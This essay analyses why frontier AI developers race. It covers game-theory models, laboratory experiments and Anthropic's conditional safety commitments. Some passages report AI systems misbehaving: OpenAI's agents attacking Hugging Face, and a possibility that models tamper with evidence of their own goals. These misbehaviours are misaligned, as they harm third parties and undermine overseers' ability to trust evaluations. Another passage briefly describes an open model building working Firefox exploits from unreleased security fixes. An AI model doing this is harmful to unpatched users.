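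A developer can keep its standard from slipping with each release by comparing every model with a fixed baseline. Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI as the baseline for its cyberattack threshold, while OpenAI considers marginal risk, which takes other developers' conduct into account. But a fixed baseline can require a company to withhold a model even when doing so would prevent no harm. It makes more sense to use both measures. Marginal risk can help a developer decide about a single release, while the total increase in risk since before generative AI is a better guide to whether all developers need a common limit.

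Neither measure is reliable yet. Anterola and colleagues describe their cyber figures as illustrative, and they found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to set a threshold. Outsiders can therefore hardly check a developer's claim that its marginal biological risk is small.

### What defenders can do with a few months

Even if one developer's restraint only delays the spread of a capability, the delay may be valuable. AISI calls this lag a preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar tools. Once a flaw is repaired, attackers can't exploit it with any model, so one developer's head start can reduce the danger from other developers' models too.

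Defenders seem to have used the time that Anthropic gave them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a spike in disclosed software vulnerabilities after Mythos Preview and says there are signs that AI is finding them at scale. Open-weight models can also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

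Disclosing a flaw does not protect users until they receive the repair. Epoch tested whether an AI model could exploit this delay. It gave GLM-5.3 a version of the Firefox browser and the public changes programmers had since made to its code, some of which were security repairs that users had not yet received. The model used these to build a working attack on each of the six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each attack took 12 to 48 hours and cost roughly $1,000, according to the Russian news report *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026). A similar attempt on Chrome failed after Epoch had spent about $100,000.

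The Firefox result means that less of the delay is useful. A company that fixes flaws promptly but takes weeks to deliver the fixes may be showing attackers where to look. After Epoch reported a flaw that all the attacks relied on, Mozilla fixed it, and software makers can shorten the wait for updates. Many other organisations cannot move so fast. Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted in The Next Web, points out that a hospital, unlike a ransomware gang, can't change its tactics in a week.

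The delay also ends with the first unprotected release. Even if four developers each give defenders six months, the defenders get only two if a fifth developer publishes an equally capable open-weight model after two months.

A few months would help much less against biological weapons. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, expects biological risks to follow the cyber risks soon. People can't be protected as quickly as software can be patched. Amodei says a new drug usually takes 7 to 8 years to pass through American or European regulation. Regulators approved COVID-19 vaccines far faster in an emergency, but that still took most of a year from the start of the pandemic. A lag of four to seven months might be long enough to tighten checks on who can order dangerous genetic material, but probably not to develop, test and distribute a vaccine.

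## Why might developers who all want to go slower still race?

The third premise is that restraint by one developer may harm that developer and achieve little. In a post on industry cooperation, OpenAI describes companies that would all prefer to release safe systems but believe they can't risk the delay, because a competitor might reach the market first. Whether they are right depends on what each company gains by racing and what it expects the others to do. Economists study such problems with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions.

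### Two games that differ by one number

Suppose two developers each choose once between caution and racing. The table shows one developer's payoffs on an arbitrary scale where higher is better. The other developer faces the same payoffs.

| Own choice | Prisoner's dilemma, rival cautious | Prisoner's dilemma, rival races | Assurance game, rival cautious | Assurance game, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
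| Caution | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Racing | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, a developer scores 1 more by racing than by being cautious, whatever its rival does. Both developers therefore race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 each they would get if both were cautious. Trust does not help, because a developer that is completely sure its rival will be cautious still does better by racing.

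The *assurance game* lowers the 4 to 2 and changes nothing else. (Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* has the same payoffs under the game's older name, Stag Hunt.) Each developer now does best by matching its rival's choice. Mutual caution and mutual racing are therefore both *equilibria*, meaning neither developer can do better by changing only its own choice. If a developer thinks its rival will be cautious with probability p, caution yields 3p on average and racing yields 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so caution is better when p is above one half. A believable promise can be enough to raise p that far, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma something has to change the payoffs, such as a fine.

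*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, lists five factors that make cooperation between AI companies more likely. Trust raises p, and the other four change the payoffs. Larger shared gains from cooperation raise the 3, less exposure to a rival that doesn't cooperate raises the 0, a smaller advantage from exploiting a cautious rival lowers the 4, and a worse outcome when everyone races lowers the 1.

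Of these changes, only raising the 3 or lowering the 4 can turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, because in the dilemma a developer does better by racing even when its rival is cautious. The other changes become useful once the game is an assurance game. For example, raising the 0 to 0.5 then means that a developer needs only one-third confidence that its rival will be cautious, instead of one-half.

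The size of the 4 depends on the advantage of being first, which Askell and colleagues admit may be small. A company that comes second can copy the leader's research, and it knows more about the market and the likely regulation. They say they are analyzing the more pessimistic cases, in which being first has at least moderate value. They also assume that companies care only about profit, although they find this implausible and warn that treating companies this way can make it come true. Imitators trail leading models by a few months. A four-month lead is worth less than a permanent one, but it also leaves the leader little room to slow down.

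Racing can also harm the developer that races. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the usual comparison and lets readers enter their own estimates of the chance of doom. In the table, if a developer racing alone has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe that leaves everybody with nothing, its expected payoff falls from 4 to 2, the same as in the assurance game. Any chance above 25% brings the payoff below 3, but this deters a developer only if it believes the chance is that high. A developer that puts the chance at 10% still expects 3.6 from racing, so two developers with the same interests may be playing different games because they disagree about the danger.

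### More rivals, closer rivals

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, presents an early model of an AI race that allows any number of teams and gives each more than two choices. Each team has a level of capability and chooses once how much safety to aim for, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 minus the winner's safety level. How much safety teams give up also depends on their enmity, or how much they mind a rival winning safely.

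In the extreme case where each team minds a rival's safe victory as much as a disaster, and all teams can see one another's capabilities, the leader sets its safety level equal to its lead, because any more caution would let the second team overtake it. With a lead of 0.2, it chooses a safety level of 0.2 and runs an 80% risk of disaster. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average lead is one third with two teams and one sixth with five, so the average risk of disaster rises from 67% to 83%.

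Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous. In the same extreme case, two teams that don't know anyone's capability, even their own, each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the risk is 50% rather than 67%. Without that knowledge, a team would be giving up safety for an uncertain improvement in its chances. A leader that can see its rival's capability knows exactly how much safety it has to give up to stay ahead.

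*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the number of firms using a different model. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work.) In its model, firms divide scarce resources between safety and speed, which raises the chance of reaching AGI first. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, more of the total goes into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

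If this is right, a merger could make the industry safer, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues include consolidation among the policies that can help in some circumstances. The largest firms would welcome that advice. But the same list includes commitment devices and cautious public entry into the race, neither of which requires fewer private firms.

### Racing against a safety threshold

Armstrong's teams decide once, but real developers can watch one another and change speed. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that choose a speed at every moment, from 0 for a pause to 1 for full speed. A firm's capability is the progress it has accumulated. A *safety threshold*, which stands for the state of safety research or society's preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. The firms run no risk while the more capable one is at or below the threshold.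 If that firm goes above it, both face a *hazard*, a chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The hazard may grow as the leading firm moves further above the threshold.

A firm earns profit at the rate e^(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. α measures how much a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β measures how much its rival's progress lowers it. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Both discount future profit at a rate r, and development costs nothing.

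In this example, g = 0.5, α = 0.4, β = 0.3 and r = 0.15, time is measured in years, and the hazard is constant above the threshold. Both firms start exactly on the threshold. If both pace, advancing at speed 0.5 forever, their profits grow by 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.3), or 5% a year, without risk. Discounted at 15%, those profits are worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05) = 10 times the current year's profit. If both race, profits grow by 10% a year, but the hazard works like extra discounting, so they are worth 1/(0.15 − 0.10 + hazard) times the current year's profit.

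| Yearly hazard above the threshold | Value to each firm if both pace | Value to each firm if both race | Which can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 10 | 12.5 | Racing only |
| 0.05 | 10 | 10 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.08 | 10 | 7.7 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.25 | 10 | 3.3 | Pacing only |

The two columns of values compare outcomes in which both firms do the same thing, but neither firm can choose such an outcome by itself. Fudenberg and Koh therefore work out separately when one firm would gain by departing from what the other expects, which gives two cutoffs.

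The lower cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β), or 0.05 here. When the hazard is below it, the firms cannot keep pacing. A firm that starts racing alone from a tie earns at least as much as it would if both raced, whatever its rival does, so either firm will break away when joint racing is worth more than joint pacing. The lower cutoff is therefore the hazard at which joint racing and joint pacing are worth the same.

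The upper cutoff is (1 − g)α, or 0.20. Above it, all-out racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing to the threshold for a while, even against a rival that never slows. Slowing from speed 1 to speed 0.5 reduces the leader's profit growth by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 a year, so it is worthwhile only if it avoids a hazard larger than that.

When the hazard is between the cutoffs, at 0.08 for example, both firms want joint pacing but may be stuck in a race. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, which uses different numbers, a firm slightly ahead slows down until its rival catches up and then resumes racing, while the rival races throughout. The leader's payoff per unit of its initial profit is 0.3396 if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races from the start. That loss of about 1.5% is enough for a profit-maximising firm to reject the slowdown. If the rival responded by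 pacing too, the same slowdown would begin a permanently safe path.

A common standard would therefore serve different purposes at different hazards. Between the cutoffs, it is needed mainly to assure each firm that the other will pace, and the prospect of a renewed race can keep both to it. Below the lower cutoff, the firms would break any standard unless somebody punished them. At a hazard of 0.03, ten years of joint racing carry about a 26% chance of disaster. Both firms still prefer joint racing because they count only their own lost profits, though the public might disagree. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also took some account of losses to society.

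Faster safety progress also helps. If g were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs would fall to 0.02 and 0.08, so the firms could sustain pacing at a hazard of 0.03. But when the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with distance from the threshold, a racing equilibrium can survive even if safety advances almost as fast as capability. In the model, the firms also cannot speed up the threshold themselves, although safety-minded developers say this is one of the main things they do.

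### Progress that rivals cannot see

Developers use new models internally before they release them, so a rival may learn of a breakthrough late. Fudenberg and Koh account for this by assuming that a model becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only after a fixed lag. During the lag, a firm that has promised to pace itself can race in secret. By the time its rival finds out and starts racing too, the first firm has a lead that it will keep.

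With the numbers above and a hazard of 0.08, pacing can last under the formula only if the lag is shorter than about two years. At a hazard of 0.06 the limit is about eight months, and at 0.05 it is zero. If the hazard is above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag, because a firm wants to avoid the danger whatever its rival is doing. Secrecy is therefore most damaging when pacing is only slightly better than racing for the firms. Embedded evaluators could shorten the lag if they can report what they see.

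Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing a rival's position makes a race worse, which seems to contradict this result. But their teams choose only once, so a leader that sees a close rival can only cut its own safety. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to a rival's move, and the expected response deters the rival from making that move. Developers may therefore need to know each other's positions once they have an agreement, even though the same knowledge may do harm without one.

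### When a larger catastrophe deters nobody

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms become more willing to pace as the danger grows. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues the opposite for a *preemption game*, a race in which each player wants to move just before the other. A firm that risks a serious, irreversible mistake normally has a reason to wait and learn more. Tan's players lose that reason because either player's failure ruins both.

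In the first table, suppose a rival will race whatever happens, and that a catastrophe is equally likely whether one developer or both race. If all goes well, the developer gets 1 by racing and 0 by being cautious. If it doesn't, the developer faces the same ruin either way. Since caution reduces neither the probability of ruin nor its severity, the developer races however terrible the catastrophe would be.

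Tan calls the resulting cases the "suicide region", where rational players deploy AGI even though they expect a net loss once they count the risk. The region grows as the catastrophe gets worse, because a worse catastrophe makes deployment less valuable but doesn't make anyone wait. Tan also expects that smaller disasters along the way would not stop the race, because the winner would still take everything.

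Tan reports that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reached a different result. They found that a prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game, like the assurance game above, when the harm from misaligned AGI outweighs the advantage of moving first. Tan attributes the difference to timing. Their players decide before the race begins, when both can still hold back, while Tan's players are already racing and assume their rival will accelerate.

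Tan's argument depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that a player's own restraint does not reduce the chance of catastrophe. That may be roughly true of misuse, since attackers can switch models, but it is much less plausible for accidents. The other is that finishing second is worth almost nothing. This is not true today, since developers who fall behind catch up within months and still find customers, but it could become true, perhaps if automated AI R&D turns a small lead into a permanent one. Developers who come to believe this will happen may race even if they are wrong.

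### What one lab's restraint achieves

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to quantify the separate reasons to race. Gan imagines three labs in a *takeoff period*, which begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Safety research accumulates over time, so a slower lab knows more about how to control each level of capability by the time it reaches it.

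Gan compares the labs' reasons by asking how much an extra month of delay must reduce the hazard before a lab accepts it. Under a common rule that maximises the three labs' joint payoff, the answer is 0.25 percentage points, which simply reflects that they would rather have the money sooner. A lab that decides alone demands about 8.3 points, made up of three parts:

- 0.25 for the same impatience
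- 0.50 because the lab counts only a third of the hazard that its speed adds, while its two rivals bear the rest
- 7.5 because a head start improves its chance of winning the commercial contest

The consequences are large, at least in the scenario Gan has chosen:

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
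| One lab nearly stops, two rivals respond | 0.06% for that lab, 35% for its rivals | Differs by lab | 57% |
| Labs choose alone, but speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

One lab's near-halt lowers the risk from 75% to 57%, which is about 27% of the reduction the same restraint would achieve if it applied to all three labs. Milder restraint by one lab achieves a similar fraction. If one lab cuts its research share to 10%, the risk falls to 68%, whereas a common rule at 10% would bring it down to 52%. This supports the third premise, but most people would still consider an 18-percentage-point reduction in the chance of a catastrophe large. The rivals even slow down a little in response in this scenario, though Gan finds that they would speed up under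 other assumptions about the prize.

The contest appears to be the main cause of the race, but its share depends on the order in which Gan removes the causes. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Removing it after making each lab bear the whole hazard it creates closes only 39%. The average is 65%, but it falls to 44% when Gan assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75%.

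Gan also tested a rule that requires labs to do more safety work but doesn't limit their speed. Raising the safety share of computing power from 5% to 25% at every lab lowers the risk from 75% to about 54%. The risk would fall further if the labs didn't respond by racing harder, putting 75% of their computing power into capability research.

All these figures are illustrative. The 75% and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed the racing speed rather than deriving it from data, then adjusted the strength of the contest until the labs chose that speed, so the model cannot be evidence that labs do race. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no strength of contest produces the assumed speed. The common rule's research share of 0.06% is close to a complete halt, which few advocates of pacing propose. The row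 with a 12-month limit is closer to what they propose, but its benefit is much smaller.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, examines whether a single lab could guarantee both that its monthly hazard stays under a ceiling and that it reaches every milestone at most 12 months late. In the scenario, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without protection, so safety research has to halve the hazard nearly six times. If the lab puts all its computing power into safety, each halving takes about 2.9 months, or 17.2 months altogether. The lab has 30 months in total, 18 for a full-speed takeoff plus 12 of delay. It can therefore keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% (17.2/30) as productive as Gan assumes.

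One way of doing this is to spend the first months entirely on safety and then develop at the usual pace. Computing power quadruples in a year in this scenario, so a lab that starts a year late can repeat its original research programme with one eighth of its computing power instead of one half, and use the rest for safety and customers. At the lowest productivity for which Gan shows that such a plan works, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. The lab gives up about 13% of the value of its services over five years.

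The model leaves out the rival, so its argument for acting alone is weaker than it sounds. The 12 months come from an estimate of how long a rival country would need to catch up if the leading one stopped, but a lab's domestic rivals may be much closer. With only two months to spare, the same calculation gives 17.2/20, so safety research would have to be at least 86% as productive as assumed, and nobody has measured how productive it is.

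In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that halts, because about four fifths of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes. A cautious leader whose rivals depend on copying can therefore pause for longer than the size of its lead suggests. But an agreement by both countries to pause becomes harder to sustain over time. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats can reach the frontier sooner, leaving the other less time to respond. In the paper's example, both countries remain willing to pay for the monitoring the agreement needs until month 18.9, or until month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much.

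### Races in the laboratory

People may behave differently from the players in a mathematical model, who always choose the option with the highest payoff. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants from the research platform Prolific as rival companies and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also had a higher immediate payoff (2.4 instead of 1 against a Safe rival, and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one). From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

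The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, and players who tied shared it. But winners could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that players' general attitude to risk would affect their choices. But the two groups chose Unsafe about equally often, and a separate test of players' attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

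The findings in the paper's title come from analyses the researchers chose afterwards, so they are weaker evidence. The clearest finding is that people copied their rivals. When a player was level in the race and had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe move by the rival nearly doubled the odds that the player would choose Unsafe next. Players who opened with Unsafe were also more likely to choose it later.

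The evidence about falling behind is less clear. When both players in a pair had just chosen Safe, those who were further ahead chose Unsafe less often. The result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect went slightly the other way. Fernández Domingos and Han say that these are associations and do not isolate the effect of one round's choice on the next.

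The size of the prize may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a nine-round race, a player who chooses Unsafe once against a rival who always chooses Safe wins by half a step and takes the whole prize of 100. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, that one choice brings only a 10% chance of a setback, so the player can expect about 99, compared with 59 if both always choose Safe and share the prize. This game resembles Tan's winner-takes-all race, but companies rarely win a market by being half a step ahead.

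The experiment also leaves out the harm to others that makes the AI race a public concern. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, while in the models of Tan, Gan, and Fudenberg and Koh, a disaster hurts everyone. Every participant had a rival, so the results cannot show how much competition added to their risk-taking. And the participants were individuals playing a short game. A company has a board, staff who can object or resign, regulators, a reputation, and years to negotiate with competitors. These could make it more careful than a player on Prolific, though investors who expect growth could have the opposite effect.

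In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues gave the same game to language models from seven sources and extended it to races with three to five players. They first tested the models' understanding of the rules, the state of the race and the expected payoffs. A model could recite the rules well and still lose track of who was ahead or miscalculate what a choice was worth.

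The models had no common strategy. Two models that chose Unsafe equally often overall could respond quite differently to risk, to a rival's last move, or to being behind. Adding players did not consistently make the models more or less reckless, contrary to Armstrong's prediction for rational teams. However, Pham and colleagues call this part of their work exploratory and do not claim to have isolated the effect of an extra player.

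The models' choices also changed when the researchers supplied the correct arithmetic or changed the required answer format, even though the rules stayed the same. If someone used such models to simulate how companies would respond to a new standard, the results might therefore reflect the wording of the instructions more than the companies' likely behavior.

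## What have AI companies promised to do alone, and what only together?

In an assurance game, a developer does best by being careful if it expects its rivals to be careful too. Frontier developers have written conditions like this into their published policies. A *unilateral commitment* is a promise that a company keeps whatever its rivals do, while a *competitor-contingent commitment* applies only if rivals lag behind or take comparable precautions. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its best-known unilateral commitment and adopted competitor-contingent ones, because it no longer thought one company could manage the risk alone. By November it had delayed its next model without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

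### How Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with higher levels required for more capable models. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the policy required Anthropic to temporarily stop training more powerful models if it could not keep up with the safeguards they needed.

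Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels mostly blank, because it did not yet know what safeguards more capable models would require. It already suspected that it could not meet some of the higher levels alone, and hoped that by the time they were needed, everyone would see the danger and governments would help. So even its unilateral promise depended on what it expected others to do.

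In February 2026 Anthropic explained why this had not worked out. The thresholds had proved hard to measure. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a longer trial in a laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available before they end. Meanwhile governments had acted slowly, and American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Finally, Anthropic thought the safeguards for the highest levels might be impossible without collective action.

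Only the point about impossible safeguards concerns what one company can do alone. Uncertain measurements make it harder to persuade rivals and governments, but they don't prevent a company from pausing. Anthropic had previously treated such uncertainty as a reason to add protection. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, gave a simpler explanation. He told Time magazine, in remarks quoted by PC Gamer, that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

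Anthropic gave SL5, the top security level on RAND's scale, as its example of a safeguard beyond its reach. For its own highest threshold, though, it now recommends security roughly at SL4. That is still difficult to achieve, but the SL5 example makes the recommended standard seem harder to meet than it is.

For each capability threshold, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now lists the company's own plan and its recommendations for the whole industry in separate columns. Anthropic expects to carry out its own plan whatever its rivals do. It uses the industry-wide recommendations to guide its planning and lobbying, but does not promise to follow them on its own. Anthropic chose this division over keeping the old structure and defining the higher levels so loosely that it would always comply.

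Anthropic expects to meet its own industry recommendations on existing weapons and on misaligned models in high-stakes settings. It does not say it expects to do so for novel weapons or automated AI R&D. Its promises are therefore weakest at the thresholds where it thinks the world needs the strongest safeguards.

### Automated AI R&D, column by column

The row for automated AI R&D shows the difference best. The table below condenses that row, and its last line adds Anthropic's view of who should judge a developer's arguments.

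| Concern | What Anthropic plans to do | What it recommends for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Outside attackers | Run "moonshot" research projects on unusually strong security | Show that no user or thief, even one with a leading state's backing, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Insiders | Keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour | Show that even people with the most access, including the chief executive, get no significant help in causing a catastrophe |
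| The models themselves | Test Claude's behaviour systematically, partly by examining its internal workings | Show that the models have no dangerous goals or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe, even if they may have tampered with the evidence |
| Ways around the filters | Find more of them internally than outside testers do | Make them unreliable even for well-funded teams |
| Who checks | At least one external reviewer comments on the company's Risk Reports | Third parties decide whether a developer's arguments are good enough |

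Anthropic's own column mostly lists activities, while the industry column lists results. A company could complete every activity and still not achieve the results. For example, Anthropic set itself the goal of matching everything that the hundreds of participants in its *bug bounty* could find. (A bug bounty pays outsiders who discover ways to get dangerous answers out of a model.) According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company reached this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, with an automated system that it compared with the bounties on its biological weapons filters. That is useful progress towards a goal specific enough to check. But the industry column requires that a state's team would fail, and outdoing several hundred bounty hunters does not show that.

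Zvi Mowshowitz argues that if the recommendations describe what it takes to keep the world safe, then a company that does less is, by its own account, not doing enough. He would still expect Anthropic to try very hard to meet them. He also cites Peter Wildeford's view that if Anthropic doesn't meet the rules it wants for everyone, at least while it is in the lead, its experiment in voluntary self-governance has largely failed.

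Anthropic can correctly answer that meeting every item in the column would not make the world safe, because other developers might not do the same. But it would remove Anthropic's own share of the danger, which matters a good deal if the danger is a misaligned model inside Anthropic.

A common standard would also make the recommendations easier to meet. Anthropic would base its security on the strongest likely attacker outside a credible common regime. Developers inside the regime would not have to guard against theft by one another, since a company that stole a rival's weights would still have to protect them.

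### Promises that depend on competitors

An appendix to the policy sets out three commitments that depend on competitors. Two concern "highly capable" models, which are those that Anthropic concludes have crossed the threshold for automated AI R&D.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
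| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it does |
| A competitor has adopted a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
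| A close competitor is careless, or Anthropic can't tell whether it is careful | No promise to delay |

The last row, which is not in the appendix, covers what the other three leave out and is probably the most common situation. Rivals have often been only months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence of a long lead. It will also seldom have strong evidence that *all* its close competitors are careful, since much of what they do is secret. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which scenario applies.

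The burden of proof therefore matters, because under the current appendix Anthropic doesn't have to delay if it is unsure about a competitor. Anthropic could instead have promised to delay unless it had strong evidence that a careless competitor was about to overtake it, so that when in doubt, it would delay.

Promises of this kind can also leave everyone racing. Suppose two developers each promise to be as careful as the other once the other has shown that it is careful. If both start out racing, neither has to slow down to keep its promise. Such commitments can preserve cooperation, but someone has to start it. Anthropic recognises that they work only if developers show one another what they are doing, and says it intends to do so.

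Other developers have set different conditions. In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. It wrote that they would protect society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection, and that its own adoption of them might depend on what those organisations did. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI may lower its own requirements if a rival releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change will not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

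OpenAI's clause at least covers the case that Anthropic's appendix leaves open. But a promise to stay more careful than the least careful rival lets standards fall as that rival's fall, although the condition about overall risk should limit how far.

If Anthropic judges that the industry as a whole poses a high absolute risk, and it defends going ahead partly because its own marginal risk is low, its policy requires it to explain its reasoning in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. The report must compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with competitors' and explain how much the comparison influenced the decision. It must also set out any benefits of continuing and what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the marginal-risk argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic to its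 public mission, must approve the report along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

This makes it harder for Anthropic's managers to argue that "the others would do it anyway," but it does not make the argument more accurate, and the people who approve it are still part of the company's own governance.

Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that the policy left it free to pause in other circumstances whenever it saw fit. But this freedom gives rivals no assurance, because every company already has it.

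### What restraint by one company has achieved

Anthropic's older promises did change its behaviour, since it developed better filters to comply with ASL-3. Anthropic points out that some other companies have since adopted similar filters against biological weapons. Rivals also copied the idea of a framework, and lawmakers then took it up. GovAI describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

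Lawmakers mainly adopted the requirement to write and publish a framework. The promise to pause did not spread in the same way, and Anthropic later dropped it.

Rules that a company writes for itself also have limits. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found small lapses, including one set of tests that was three days late and some tests that lacked basic techniques for bringing out what a model could do. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and disclosed them voluntarily.

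More troubling, in May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders or employees working for a foreign state. Anthropic reasoned that the relevant danger came from large numbers of people getting past the filters, and that the few employees capable of stealing a model hardly affected it. That argument may well be right, but an outside regulator would at least have asked for it before the standard changed.

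AI companies have delayed their work much less often than they have added paperwork or filters. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, including well-known researchers, but no major laboratory paused. The letter asked them all to stop at once, but it included no way to check who had stopped and no penalty for carrying on.

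Anthropic and OpenAI both delayed some of their work in 2026. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up a significant part of a lead of several months. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that in September OpenAI suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models to concentrate on safety. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a 30 November essay by the company, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman, describes the competitive disadvantage from that suspension as real.

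So companies do sometimes slow down alone. But OpenAI's first pause followed a serious accident, and neither company stayed away from the market for long. By 17 November OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of the model whose hacking ability had worried it in August. A delay of weeks fits the third premise, that restraint may harm a developer and achieve little, because a delay shorter than a developer's lead often does it little harm. Nobody has yet tested whether a frontier developer would hold back while a rival overtook it.

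### From a conditional pause to a partial slowdown

In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published *When AI builds itself*, an essay on *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. The institute wrote that this was not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its software, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*.

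Anthropic favoured a pause only if several well-resourced laboratories at or near the frontier, in several countries, stopped under the same conditions, Fortune (2026) reports. It conceded that one company could pause more easily alone, but expected this mostly to give the lead to whoever kept going. It loosely modelled the joint pause on the arms control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* found the proposal short on specifics and quotes Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about algorithms and society, who did not think it was a genuine call to slow down.

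OpenAI gave a different answer that week, saying that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules and that no single laboratory, company or interest group should decide the pace of innovation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In July, employees of AI companies issued their own statement, titled "Pacing the Frontier".

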